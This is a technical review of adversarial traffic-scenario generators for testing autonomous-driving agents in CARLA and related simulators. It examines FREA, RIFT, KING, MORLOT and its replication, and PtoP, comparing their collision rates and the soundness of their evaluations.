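Nobody can try every policy, so a neural network estimates V from 300,000 recorded samples. Two rule-based drivers supplied 100,000 each in normal traffic, and one of them supplied another 100,000 while an adversary attacked it. For each recorded action, a second network learns the value

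Q(s, a) = 0.02 × h(s) + 0.98 × max{h(s), V(s′)}

where s′ is the next state. The estimate of V(s) should match the safest action, not the average one, so its training penalises values above Q nine times as heavily as values below it.

An invented case shows how this can go wrong. The ego vehicle is safe for now, and it will stay safe if it brakes (Q = −1) but will certainly crash if it drives on (Q = 17.6). If the recorded drivers braked half the time, the estimate settles at about 0.9, which is above zero, so the state counts as hopeless even though braking works. If they braked 70% of the time, the estimate is about −0.2, and the state counts as escapable. The estimate therefore depends partly on how the recorded drivers behaved, and it may stop some fair attacks too early. *FREA* reports that the region was unstable under different settings, mainly because of too little data.

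The adversary then trains with PPO to control a nearby car. It is rewarded for reaching a point on the ego vehicle's route and penalized for hitting other traffic, but it gets no bonus for hitting the ego vehicle. This reward applies only while the ego vehicle has an escape at both the current step and the next. Otherwise, the adversary is trained to restore the escape.

### What the limit changed

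The tests took place at junctions in Town05 and Town02, with Expert, a rule-based privileged driver, controlling the ego vehicle. The baselines were the same adversary with no limit and one that was only penalized for leaving the ego vehicle no escape. For runs that ended in a collision, the last column gives the distance between the two cars when the ego vehicle could no longer escape.

| Adversary | Town | Collision rate | Share of the collision course with no escape | Distance when escape was lost |
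|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Town05 | 37.5% | 35.6% | 10.6 m |
| Penalty | Town05 | 11.3% | 34.9% | 9.1 m |
| FREA | Town05 | 5.0% | 31.1% | 6.3 m |
| No limit | Town02 | 30.0% | 51.2% | 12.4 m |
| Penalty | Town02 | 24.3% | 45.4% | 9.2 m |
| FREA | Town02 | 5.7% | 27.2% | 4.9 m |

The fall in collisions is large and doesn't depend on the feasibility estimate. The last two columns are weaker evidence because they depend on that estimate, and FREA was trained on it. Replaying each crash with a second driver, as Kang and colleagues did with CaRL, would be a stronger check.

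FREA's traffic causes few collisions, but it still appears more dangerous than ordinary traffic. In Town05, the imitation agent PlanT crashed in 1% of runs when CARLA's autopilot drove the other cars and in about 10% when FREA did. Expert's crash rate rose from 0% to about 5%. FREA's results hardly depended on which agent it had trained against. The unlimited adversary's results varied more, with PlanT crashing in 61% of runs when the adversary had trained against Expert and in 45% when it had trained against PlanT itself.

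Training a new PPO agent in FREA's traffic helped only a little when the agent was tested against FREA. In Town05, the agent crashed in 31% of runs, compared with 39% for an agent trained in ordinary traffic. In Town02, the rates were 73% and 79%. In ordinary Town05 traffic, training with FREA lowered the collision rate from 11% to 3%, while training against the unlimited adversary raised it to 17%.

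The adversary's input contains no map, and some of its attacks look absurd. It crossed a solid line to reach the ego vehicle, reversed to try again after missing, and caused a traffic jam at a junction. The ego vehicle may have been able to escape in all these cases, but few real drivers would behave this way.

### Measuring realism

FREA's lead author worked on a second system that starts from human driving. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *RIFT*, used Pluto, a network that had learned from recorded real traffic to propose many possible paths for a car. They kept the part that proposes paths unchanged and used reinforcement learning in CARLA to retrain only the part that chooses among them. Each path's reward counts relative to the others proposed at the same moment:

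A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

The car can therefore change its preferences, but it still has to pick a path that the network learned from human drivers.

The team measured realism by how closely the cars' speeds and accelerations followed a bell curve and by how far their speeds strayed from a target. RIFT scored 0.97 out of 1 on the bell-curve test for speed, compared with 0.87 for the penalty version of FREA. That test is a rough measure of realism. Real speeds near a junction don't follow a bell curve, because many cars are stopped and many others drive close to the limit.

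Chen and colleagues also tested two agents, PDM-Lite and PlanT, in each kind of traffic. "Blocked" is the share of runs in which another car obstructed the agent.

| Traffic | Collisions per km | PDM-Lite driving score | PDM-Lite blocked | PlanT driving score | PlanT blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluto, no RL | 5.1 | 77.8 | 23% | 42.5 | 47% |
| PPO adversary | 14.0 | 76.3 | 30% | 36.4 | 43% |
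| FREA | 30.4 | 83.5 | 20% | 39.6 | 57% |
| RIFT | 6.8 | 94.8 | 0% | 44.3 | 40% |

PDM-Lite's driving score fell by 16 points in FREA's traffic. It committed no infractions and lost all the points by not finishing its routes, probably because other cars blocked its way. A tester who looked only at the driving score would wrongly conclude that PDM-Lite had driven badly.

PlanT's infraction score (1 is perfect) was 0.64 in RIFT's traffic and 0.73 in FREA's. PlanT also drove further in RIFT's traffic, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. Even so, RIFT's traffic exposed at least as many driving faults as FREA's, although only FREA's was trained to attack.

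### A limit based on physics

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, object that FREA's region depends on particular driving programs and may rule out situations that a better driver could survive. They calculate the limit from physics instead. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the shortest stopping distance is

d = v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a is the strongest possible braking. If the gap is smaller than d, the method checks whether the car could swerve far enough in the time left, using the distance ½at² for sideways acceleration. An RL adversary then looks for danger as long as the result stays above a threshold, and backs off when it falls below.

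The formula assumes the car reacts instantly, so its stopping distance at 50 km/h would be 12 metres, not the 19 calculated earlier. Hitting a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead would therefore count as avoidable. The calculation also covers only the ego vehicle and its attacker, so a swerve into a wall or a third car can count as an escape.

On SafeBench's scenarios, ScenePilot reached an average collision rate of 89.3% against SAC, PPO and TD3, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene. The averages for ChatScene and the four original generators exactly match those in ChatScene's paper, so they may come from that paper rather than new runs. Retraining a SAC agent on ScenePilot's scenes reduced its collision rate on held-out routes from 85.4% to 7.2%. The retrained agent's overall score of 0.898 is close to what a parked car would get under SafeBench's published weights, so the score doesn't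 rule out that the agent had learned to stop.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also requires that someone be responsible for the crash. Its method could attribute responsibility in 88.7% of the scenarios from its own generator, about twice the share for the best outside method.

Ruan and colleagues also tested stronger agents than SafeBench's. They generated 100 unprotected left-turn scenarios against CARLA's autopilot and replayed them with six other drivers. PPO crashed in 88%, SAC in 79%, and TD3 in 57%. CARLA's rule-based BehaviorAgent crashed in 77%, but the imitation agent TransFuser crashed in only 16%, and AIM-BEV, a privileged imitation agent, in 15%. Collisions were therefore avoidable in most of these scenarios, and the very high collision rates on SafeBench are due in large part to its weak agents.

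## KING: finding collisions by gradient and retraining an imitation agent

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) finds collisions using gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. It calculates how a small change to each steering and throttle command of the surrounding cars would affect their distance to the ego vehicle, then changes all the commands at once in the direction that brings a collision closer. The attacking drivers in the last section learned by trial and error, and black-box methods such as Bayesian optimisation use only each run's final score, so neither approach shows which part of a car's path to change.

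### The kinematic bicycle model

Gradient descent needs equations of motion with known derivatives, which CARLA's physics engine doesn't supply. KING replaces the engine with the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as a bicycle whose wheels never skid. The equations and the settings that fit them to CARLA's cars come from Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*:

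dx/dt = v × cos(θ + β)

dy/dt = v × sin(θ + β)

dv/dt = a

dθ/dt = (v / r) × sin β

tan β = r / (f + r) × tan φ

The car has position (x, y), heading θ, speed v and acceleration a, and its front wheel points at an angle φ. The distances from the car's centre to its front and rear axles are f and r, and β is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. If f and r are both 1.5 metres and φ is 10 degrees, β is about 5 degrees. At 5 metres per second, the car turns by about 17 degrees per second.

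A car in this model can't slide sideways, turn on the spot, or reverse, so an attacker can't back up for a second attempt the way one of FREA's did.

Each run lasts 20 seconds, divided into 80 steps of 0.25 seconds. Every surrounding car has two commands per step, so the search adjusts 160 numbers for one car and 640 for four. The search uses CARLA's maps but this simplified physics.

### What the search minimises

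KING looks for the commands that give the lowest total cost:

C = C_ego + λ × C_cars + γ × C_road

The first term draws one car toward the ego vehicle:

C_ego = min over cars i of (1/T) × Σ d(ego, car i)

Here d is the shortest distance between the two cars' outlines at each step, and T is the number of steps. Only the car with the lowest average distance counts, which discourages several cars from converging on the ego vehicle at once.

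The second term keeps the surrounding cars apart:

C_cars = −min(smallest distance between any two of them, 1.25 metres)

The third, C_road, applies a penalty at each corner of each car, and the penalty becomes large about half a metre from the edge of the drivable area. *Supplementary Material for KING* (Hanselmann et al., 2022) gives the weights for four surrounding cars as λ = 3 and γ = 20.

A search succeeds if the ego vehicle collides with another car while all the surrounding cars stay on the road and avoid each other. With four cars, KING succeeded in 78.75% of scenarios. Without the road term it succeeded in 66.25%, and without the separation term in 57.50%.

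The cost function has no term for traffic rules. It treats the oncoming lane as drivable, and Hanselmann and colleagues show cars drifting into that lane or changing lanes for no apparent reason. The generated scenarios also have no traffic lights, so at a junction that normally has them, it may be unclear which car should have waited.

### The gradient path

Changing another car's steering affects its distance to the ego vehicle in two ways: it moves the other car, and it changes the driving policy's input, so the ego vehicle may brake or swerve. Calculating the second effect requires derivatives of the rendered image and of the driving network, which is slow in general and impossible with CARLA's cameras and lidar.

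KING leaves the second effect out of the gradient, as if the ego vehicle would drive the same way whatever the other cars did. The reaction enters only when the scenario runs again:

1. Simulate the scenario with the policy driving the ego vehicle.
2. Stop if the search has succeeded.
3. Otherwise, work backwards through the bicycle model to find how each command affected the cost at every later step.
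4. Change the commands and return to step 1, for up to three minutes of computing.

### One update in numbers

In a made-up example, a car drives 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane. Both travel at 4 metres per second, and the run lasts four steps. The cost is the gap averaged over the four steps, which is 10 metres.

An extra 1 m/s² of acceleration during the first step would raise the leading car's speed by 0.25 m/s. The gap would be 0.0625 metres larger after the second step, 0.125 after the third and 0.1875 after the fourth. The average increase over the four steps is 0.094 metres, which is the gradient for the first command. Later commands have smaller gradients because they have less time to affect the gap.

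Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from each command:

a ← a − η × ∂C/∂a

With a step size η of 10, the update is:

| Step | Gradient | Old acceleration | New acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 | 0 | −0.94 m/s² |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0 | −0.47 m/s² |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0 | −0.16 m/s² |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leading car now brakes gently, which would shrink the final gap to 9.76 metres if the ego vehicle kept its speed. In the next run, the ego vehicle may also brake and recover some of the gap, and the next update starts from that result.

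KING's own steps are much smaller. Its optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradients so that the first update changes each command by about 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1. With one surrounding car, KING makes about 100 updates in the three minutes.

### The starting traffic and the agents

KING starts from ordinary traffic rather than random positions. It collects 714 ego routes through junctions in Town03 to Town06. For each one, it chooses routes for the other cars that start and end between 4 and 100 metres from the ego route. A rule-based expert then drives these cars without collisions, and the search starts from the expert's commands.

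KING mainly targeted AIM-BEV, a privileged imitation agent that receives a map-like picture of the 38 metres ahead of it. KING also attacked an early version of TransFuser, which uses a front camera and lidar. Both agents act on a single frame, so they can't detect how fast other cars are moving. In ordinary CARLA tests on 82 crowded junction routes in Town10, each crashed on about 17% of routes, compared with 4% for the expert.

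### What the expert's run proves

Once KING has found a collision, the other cars keep the same paths while the expert drives the ego vehicle through the scenario. The expert predicts the movements of all cars within 30 metres by assuming they will keep their current throttle and steering. It predicts one second ahead on open road and four seconds ahead in junctions. If it predicts a collision, it brakes. Otherwise it drives at 4 metres per second, or 5 in junctions.

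With four surrounding cars, KING found collisions in 63 of 80 scenarios, and the expert avoided 48 of them. A simpler method, which randomly shifted one car shortly before its closest approach, produced at most 26 solvable collisions from the same number of scenarios.

The expert's success shows that the scenario is solvable, but not that the tested agent could have avoided the collision once the danger was visible. The expert knows the true speed of every car, which a single frame doesn't show. Because the other cars no longer react, the expert may avoid the collision just by reaching the crossing point a second earlier or later.

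In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a stricter check in scenarios built from recorded real drives rather than in CARLA. They look for a change of speed or a sideways move that begins only after the attacking car has set off and still prevents the crash. This rules out escapes that depend on driving differently from the start.

A crash may still be avoidable when the expert fails to avoid it, because this expert responds to danger only by braking and fails any scenario that requires swerving or accelerating. Discarding the scenarios in which it crashes does little harm in training, because the expert has no good driving to demonstrate in them, but discarding them from a test may remove some of the hardest avoidable crashes.

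### KING against black-box search

Hanselmann and colleagues compared KING with five black-box methods on 80 routes, with one, two or four surrounding cars. All had the same starting traffic, constraints and three-minute limit per route. SimBA is a random search that keeps only changes that lower the cost, CMA-ES is an evolutionary method, and Bandit-TD estimates gradients from small trial changes. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average computing time needed to find collisions in half of the scenarios.

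| Method | 1 car | 2 cars | 4 cars | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.50%, 9.3 s | 68.75%, 7.4 s | 68.75%, 15.2 s | 66.67%, 9.7 s |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.75%, 11.9 s | 68.75%, 10.0 s | 63.75%, 22.1 s | 65.00%, 14.3 s |
| SimBA | 60.00%, 14.1 s | 71.25%, 14.4 s | 61.25%, 19.7 s | 64.17%, 15.8 s |
| CMA-ES | 67.50%, 9.3 s | 75.00%, 6.7 s | 62.50%, 9.4 s | 68.33%, 8.2 s |
| Bandit-TD | 37.50%, – | 30.00%, – | 21.25%, – | 29.58%, – |
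| KING, both effects | 81.25%, 17.6 s | 76.25%, 11.6 s | 80.00%, 13.1 s | 79.17%, 14.1 s |
| KING | 86.25%, 10.0 s | 82.50%, 7.0 s | 78.75%, 6.4 s | 82.50%, 7.8 s |

KING's overall success rate is 16 percentage points higher than random search's, with a 95% margin of error of about ±8 points if the scenarios are independent. It is 14 points higher than that of CMA-ES, the best competing method. The paper claims a 20% higher success rate, which is a relative increase.

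Random changes to ordinary traffic made AIM-BEV crash in two-thirds of the scenarios. With one surrounding car, random search caused crashes in half of the scenarios slightly sooner than KING did. The gradient helped mainly with the harder half of the scenarios, and with four cars it also saved time. Bayesian optimisation, which has to model hundreds of parameters here, did no better than random search.

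Including the ego vehicle's reaction in the gradient nearly doubled the time per update and lowered the overall success rate. With four cars, though, this method found one more collision than the simpler version. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the reaction to matter more against agents that are harder to attack.

The comparison counts all collisions, including those the expert could not avoid. The team reported the solvable share only for KING and for the method that shifts a single car, so it's unclear how far KING leads the black-box methods in solvable tests.

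KING also found collisions for TransFuser in about 80% of scenarios with four cars, using CARLA to render the sensor data. For both agents, the most common collision types included cut-ins, head-on collisions and the ego vehicle running into the car in front.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

*ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) ran KING on recorded Waymo traffic with up to 32 vehicles per scene. It used a different simulator, Waymax, which is itself differentiable. KING made the agent crash in only 73 of the 149 scenarios that had been free of collisions.

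The distance cost caused several problems. If a car ahead of the ego vehicle already points slightly away from it, turning further away slows the car's progress along the line between the two, which briefly shortens the distance. The gradient therefore favours a sharper turn, and the car swings across the road when it could have braked. A car behind the ego vehicle tends to line up with it and rear-end it, which the ego vehicle often can't prevent. The search can also stay fixed on a parked car because it was closest in the first run.

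ReGentS blocks the misleading steering updates and does not use parked cars, or most cars directly behind the ego vehicle, as attackers. These changes raised the number of collisions to 90 of 149.

### SAGA's comparison

*SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025; journal issue March 2026) reports a 2% improvement over KING. It uses the same four CARLA towns and also moves cars with a bicycle model, but adds a cost for the difference in speed between the attacker and the ego vehicle. It defines success as KING does, so a scenario doesn't have to be solvable to count.

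The evidence that SAGA improves on KING is weak. With one car, SAGA's success rate is 86.25%, the same as KING's published figure. With four cars, its best result is 80.0% against KING's 78.75%, a difference of one scenario in 80. KING also reached 80.00% when its gradient included the ego vehicle's reaction.

Wang and colleagues also used a much newer graphics processor, an RTX 4090 instead of KING's RTX 2080 Ti. Their figure for CMA-ES with one car matches the one in KING's paper, so they may not have rerun some of the baselines. If so, SAGA's speed advantage could come from the hardware.

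SAGA's claim of greater variety has a problem too. The paper gives the entropy of its collision types, a measure of how evenly they are spread, as 2.84 bits, compared with 2.51 for KING. But it also puts 52% of SAGA's collisions in a single one of ten types, which would limit the entropy to about 2.5 bits, so the 2.84 bits and the 52% can't describe the same grouping.

### Retraining AIM-BEV

To improve AIM-BEV, Hanselmann and colleagues collected about 300 collisions that the expert could avoid, all from scenarios with four cars around the ego vehicle. They held out 20% for testing and made sure that no ego starting point appeared in both the training and test sets. The expert's driving in KING's scenarios provided about 8,000 training samples, compared with 91,000 from ordinary traffic.

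The team then trained the agent further from its existing weights (fine-tuning) on three datasets. In the mixed version, each training batch contained 60% ordinary and 40% adversarial samples. The team ran the Town10 tests in CARLA itself, with hand-made scenarios.

| Fine-tuning data | Collisions, held-out KING scenarios | Collisions, Town10 | Route completion, Town10 | Driving score, Town10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
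| None | 100% | 17.5% | 93.9% | 86.7 |
| Ordinary only | 57.1% | 19.5% | 95.7% | 86.9 |
| Adversarial only | 28.6% | 6.1% | 91.9% | 88.4 |
| Mixed | 28.6% | 8.1% | 94.4% | 90.2 |

The initial collision rate is 100% because the team selected scenarios in which the original agent crashed. More training on only ordinary traffic reduced the rate to 57%, although it taught the agent nothing new about dangerous situations. The other cars follow fixed paths, so a slight change in driving style can be enough to avoid a collision. The adversarial data therefore accounts for only the further drop from 57% to 29%.

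Training only on adversarial data gave the fewest collisions in Town10, but the agent completed less of its routes. Training on the mixed data kept most of the reduction in collisions without lowering route completion, and it gave the highest driving score.

### General robustness or a fit to the attack?

The Town10 results are the best evidence that what the agent learned generalizes. Neither the ordinary nor the adversarial training data came from that town, and KING did not create the test scenarios. Training on the mixed data reduced collisions from about 14 of 82 routes to about 7, while training on ordinary data alone did not reduce them. Each figure averages three evaluations of the same trained agent, so the results don't show how much collisions would vary between training runs.

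The improvement may not extend far beyond junctions. The Town10 routes are short crossings where several cars enter at once, much like KING's own scenarios. On the original Longest6 benchmark, which includes rural roads and highways, the driving score rose only from 35.4 to 38.8. The standard deviation after fine-tuning was 3.0, so this gain could be due to chance.

Hanselmann and colleagues did not report a new KING search against the retrained agent. The held-out scenarios were tailored to the old agent, so the retrained agent may still crash in other scenarios that a new search would find. In the walking-robot experiment by Kang and colleagues, retraining reduced the failures found by one search method but increased those found by another.

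Gains from adversarial data can be much smaller than KING's. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three camera-based agents on their generated scenarios and compared them with copies fine-tuned on the original scenes. In open-loop testing on the adversarial test set, the agents fine-tuned on generated scenarios had collision rates 9% to 13% lower, in relative terms, than the copies.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) gives more direct evidence that agents fit to the attacks they are trained on. In its tests, each RL agent tended to do best on scenarios from the generator used to train it. The paper's own method, SAGE, varies how aggressive the traffic is. In scenarios from other generators, the agent trained with SAGE came a close second on collisions and completed more of its routes than any other agent. Training on attacks of varying strength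 may therefore generalize better than training on only the strongest ones.

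## Changing the traffic during the run: MORLOT and its replication

In online testing, a tester program watches the run and chooses the next disturbance while the ego vehicle is still driving. If the ego vehicle speeds up behind another car, for example, the tester can make that car slow down. KING instead changes the other cars' commands between runs, and MDPFuzz changes only where the cars start. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* uses "online testing" more broadly, for any test in which the network drives inside a simulator.

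MORLOT (Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing) acts step by step, like the adversarial drivers described earlier. Those drivers finish training before the test begins, but MORLOT learns during the test, so its failed attempts use up part of the test budget.

### How MORLOT chooses a disturbance

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) tested MORLOT on the original 2021 version of TransFuser, the imitation agent that ANTI-CARLA and KING also attacked. The tests used a straight road, a left turn and a right turn in Town05, the only standard town missing from that agent's training data. Each run began in sunny weather, with one car 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and one pedestrian 20 metres away on a footpath.

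MORLOT tries to make the agent break six requirements. The ego vehicle must stay in its lane, avoid other vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects such as traffic signs, reach its destination in time, and obey traffic lights.

At each step, MORLOT reads a state of 19 numbers, which cover the motion of both cars and the pedestrian, the weather, the fog and the light. It then raises or lowers one of these settings, or does nothing:

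| Setting | Change per step | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Leading car's throttle | 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| Leading car's steering | 0.01 | −1 to 1 |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0.05 m/s | 0.3 to 1.5 m/s |
| Pedestrian's direction, along each of two axes | 0.1 | −1 to 1 |
| Angle of the light source | 2.5 degrees | −30 to 120 degrees |
| Weather, from clear to thunderstorm | 2.5 | 0 to 100 |
| Fog | 2.5 | 0 to 100 |

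Haq and colleagues used small steps to keep the scenarios realistic. They also restricted the actors' behaviour to rule out trivial failures, such as a pedestrian running into the ego vehicle. They count a scenario as realistic if it is physically possible, even if it is unlikely. For instance, they accept a leading car that drifts out of its lane and back, because its driver might be incapacitated.

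The limits on the weather still allow rapid changes. If the simulator takes 20 steps per second, 40 weather changes in a row, one per step, turn a clear sky into a thunderstorm in two seconds.

MORLOT learns by Q-learning, a form of RL that keeps a table with one value for each action in each state. The value estimates how much reward will follow. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and reaching state *s′*, the program updates the table:

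Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.01 × [r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over all actions *a′* available in the new state. Suppose the old value is 5, the reward is 12 and the best value in the new state is 10. The updated value is 5 + 0.01 × (12 + 9 − 5) = 5.16. Each update is small, so the program has to visit a state many times before its values become informative.

For most requirements, the reward is 1 divided by the distance to a violation, or 1,000,000 when the violation happens. The traffic-light reward is zero until the ego vehicle runs a red light.

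MORLOT keeps a separate table for each requirement. At every step, it uses the table for whichever unbroken requirement had the highest reward at the previous step, because that one seems closest to failing. If the leading car is 10 metres away and the pedestrian 20, it uses the table for collisions with the car. The share of actions it takes at random falls from 100% to 10% over the first 48 minutes of a four-hour search.

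### The original result

Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with random search and two evolutionary methods, MOSA and FITEST. The evolutionary methods have to fix the whole sequence of up to 2,500 changes before a run starts. Each method searched each route ten times, for four hours at a time. The table gives the average number of requirements broken per search, calculated from the published counts:

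| Route | MORLOT | Random | MOSA | FITEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Left turn | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Right turn | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

MORLOT's lead over random search was statistically significant on every route (Mann–Whitney test, p-values of about 0.001 or less). When a MORLOT search was paired with a random one, the MORLOT search found violations of more requirements in 91% to 99% of pairs, counting ties as half.

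MORLOT made the ego vehicle hit the leading car in all ten searches on the straight road and all ten on the left turn, while the other three methods never did so in 90 searches. This difference should have raised suspicion, but Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the leading car well enough.

### A collision that only one method could count

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reran the published code and found a different explanation. A setting called "RL", at first undocumented, controlled how the program detected violations.

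CARLA's sensors report a collision as soon as the outlines of two objects touch, and the program writes each report to a file. With the setting on, which was the default, the program reads and deletes this file at every step. MORLOT works correctly this way, but the random tester reads the file only at the end of a run, so it misses nearly all the reports.

The random tester then has to rely on the calculated distance between objects, and a collision is recorded only when that distance reaches zero. The program measures the distance between the objects' centres, so it can still be above zero when two cars touch. The logs often showed a distance just above zero when the sensors had already detected a crash.

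Giamattei and colleagues ran MORLOT and both versions of random testing 20 times per route, for 720 hours in total. These are the average numbers of violations per four-hour search:

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensor reports | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensor reports, random testing matched MORLOT almost exactly. It also caused about as many collisions with the leading car (9.2 per search on the left turn, compared with MORLOT's 9.6). The distance-only version recorded no such collisions on any route, as in the original paper.

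The team also compared the methods by the share of requirements broken. A Friedman test, which checks whether any of the methods differ, gave p-values below 0.00001 on every route. Dunn tests, which compare the methods in pairs, found no significant difference between MORLOT and random testing with sensor reports (p = 1.00, 0.86 and 1.00). Both beat the distance-only version, with p-values below 0.0001.

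A non-significant result alone doesn't prove that the two methods are equal, but their averages are also nearly the same. The comparison is fair because both testers had the same actions, routes, time and collision detection. The same fault may have affected MOSA and FITEST, which also recorded no collisions with the leading car in the original study, but the replication didn't rerun them.

### Why MORLOT did not learn

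MORLOT's description of the state was too detailed for a table. The original paper describes a coarse grid for positions and rounded speeds, but Giamattei and colleagues found that the code joined all 19 unrounded values into one string. Speeds of 5.13 and 5.14 metres per second therefore led to different rows. The table grew almost as fast as the number of actions because states rarely repeated, so MORLOT could hardly ever use what it had learned.

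Rounding alone might not have been enough. The weather, fog and light settings have about 103,000 combinations, before counting positions or speeds. A four-hour search allows about 48 five-minute runs, or at most 120,000 steps.

The six rewards also misdirected the search. MORLOT usually found violations of the easy requirements first, then targeted collisions with fixed objects, because the ego vehicle was often fairly close to one, which made the reward high. TransFuser never hit a fixed object in any of the replication's searches, so MORLOT wasted the rest of its time. The reward for making the ego vehicle miss its destination was also unhelpful, because it was highest at the start of the route and fell as the vehicle advanced, almost regardless of what MORLOT did.

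Giamattei and colleagues then gave Q-learning a single goal, hitting the leading car, which removed the conflict between rewards. It still did no better than random testing (p = 1.00 on all three routes) and chose each action about equally often. The conflict can't have been the only problem, and the oversized table is more likely to be the main cause.

### A tester that learned

The team replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the 19 numbers. Similar states give similar estimates, so the tester can apply what it has learned to states it has never seen. The team kept the original actions and reward, and gave the network one goal at a time.

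DQN caused about twice as many collisions with the leading car as random testing on the straight road and the right turn. On the straight road, it found its first collision an hour earlier on average. On the left turn, it did worse than random testing. The team later tried two other goals, with these results over 20 searches per method and route:

| Goal | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
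| Hit the leading car | DQN better (p = 0.004) | Random better (p = 0.002) | DQN better (p = 0.003) |
| Leave the lane | No clear difference (p = 0.32) | No clear difference (p = 0.69) | No clear difference (p = 0.16) |
| Hit the pedestrian | Random better (p = 0.005) | No clear difference (p = 0.0505) | Random better (p = 0.022) |

DQN was significantly better than random testing in two of the nine comparisons and significantly worse in three. The claim that it is better therefore holds only for collisions with the leading car on two routes.

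However, DQN tended to do better where random testing found few collisions. Random testing caused about one collision with the leading car per search on the straight road and fewer on the right turn, where DQN won, but about eleven on the left turn, where DQN lost. For pedestrians, DQN did better only on the left turn, where random testing found the fewest collisions, and the difference just missed statistical significance. Giamattei and colleagues conclude that RL is most useful where failures are hard to find at random. In the OpenPilot tests, too, search had an advantage only for rare failures.

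The leading car's paths explain the difference between the routes. In most crashes, the leading car hit a roadside obstacle and stopped with its tail in the ego vehicle's lane, and TransFuser failed to avoid it. On the straight road and the right turn, DQN learned to steer the leading car into the obstacles on the right.

On the left turn, an obstacle stood straight ahead of the starting point. Random testing usually drove the leading car into it, because only 4 of the 17 actions affect that car and their effects tend to cancel out. DQN steered the leading car closer to the ego vehicle to earn the distance reward, so the car missed the obstacle.

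The many collisions may therefore have a single cause, TransFuser's failure to react properly to a stopped car partly in its lane. A good driver should handle that if there is enough room to brake. Neither team had a second agent drive the failed runs, so nobody knows how many of the crashes were avoidable.

To improve the tester, Giamattei and colleagues suggest describing positions relative to the ego vehicle, holding each action for several steps, and using larger actions such as "change lane". They also suggest rewarding the estimated probability of a collision instead of closeness. Researchers have not settled whether a tester needs a separate reward for each requirement. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares separate rewards with a single combined reward and reports similar effectiveness in many cases.

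### Better starting positions for online testers

An online tester can do little if the other cars start too far from the ego vehicle to affect it. Town04 has 372 spawn points, so there are about 2.5 quadrillion ways to place the ego vehicle and five other cars. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents PtoP, which chooses starting positions and then passes the scenario to an existing online tester.

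PtoP first generates random starts and picks the one least like any it has already run. A small neural network, the hazard model, then estimates how dangerous each road user's starting position is. It learns from near misses as well as crashes, using distance, heading and closing speed around the moment the road user came closest to the ego vehicle.

Next, PtoP adjusts the five most dangerous road users, which it calls particles. Each particle x_i consists of a distance along the road, a sideways distance and a heading, all relative to the ego vehicle. The method, Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), calculates a direction for each one:

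φ(x_i) = (1/N) × Σ_j [k(x_j, x_i) × τ × g_j + β × ∇k(x_j, x_i)]

x_i ← clip(x_i + ε × φ(x_i))

N is the number of particles, and g_j is the direction in which the predicted danger rises fastest for particle *j*. The similarity k is 1 for identical particles and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The first term moves particles toward higher predicted danger, and the second, which uses the gradient of k with respect to x_j, pushes similar particles apart. The constants τ and β set the strength of the two effects, and ε sets the step size.

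Suppose two cars start 20 and 22 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, and the predicted danger rises by 0.1 for each metre a car moves closer. With k = exp(−distance²/4), τ = β = 1 and ε = 4, the nearer car moves to about 19.0 metres and the other to about 22.5. Without the second term, both cars would move closer by the same amount.

To avoid bad placements, PtoP clips each position to the extent of the map and pushes apart any two particles closer than one lane width. Neither step keeps a car on the road or facing the right way, although Liang and colleagues say that the two make every start physically plausible. Two cars in the same lane could still overlap, because a lane is narrower than a typical car is long. The published update does not move cars back to CARLA's spawn points, but the program may do so afterwards, since its coverage measure counts only starts within 5 centimetres of a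 spawn point.

### What the better starts added

Liang and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0, Autoware and CARLA's own Traffic Manager. Apollo and Autoware are full driving stacks, with separate modules for tasks such as perception, planning and control. Traffic Manager is the simple program that drives CARLA's background cars, though the paper's abstract calls it a "native end-to-end system". None of the three is a single learned policy like TransFuser, so the results give little indication of how well PtoP would work on such agents.

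Each scenario had 20 other road users. A violation meant colliding with another vehicle, crossing a solid line, running a red light, or standing still for more than 15 seconds with a clear way ahead. In Town01, PtoP caused Apollo to commit violations in 23.06% of runs, compared with 18.06% for GARL, which combines a genetic algorithm with RL. This relative increase of 27.68% is the largest reported gain.

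A better comparison uses the same online tester, modelled on KING, with different ways of choosing the starts. The table gives the share of runs in which Apollo committed a violation, from four sets of 400 runs per town:

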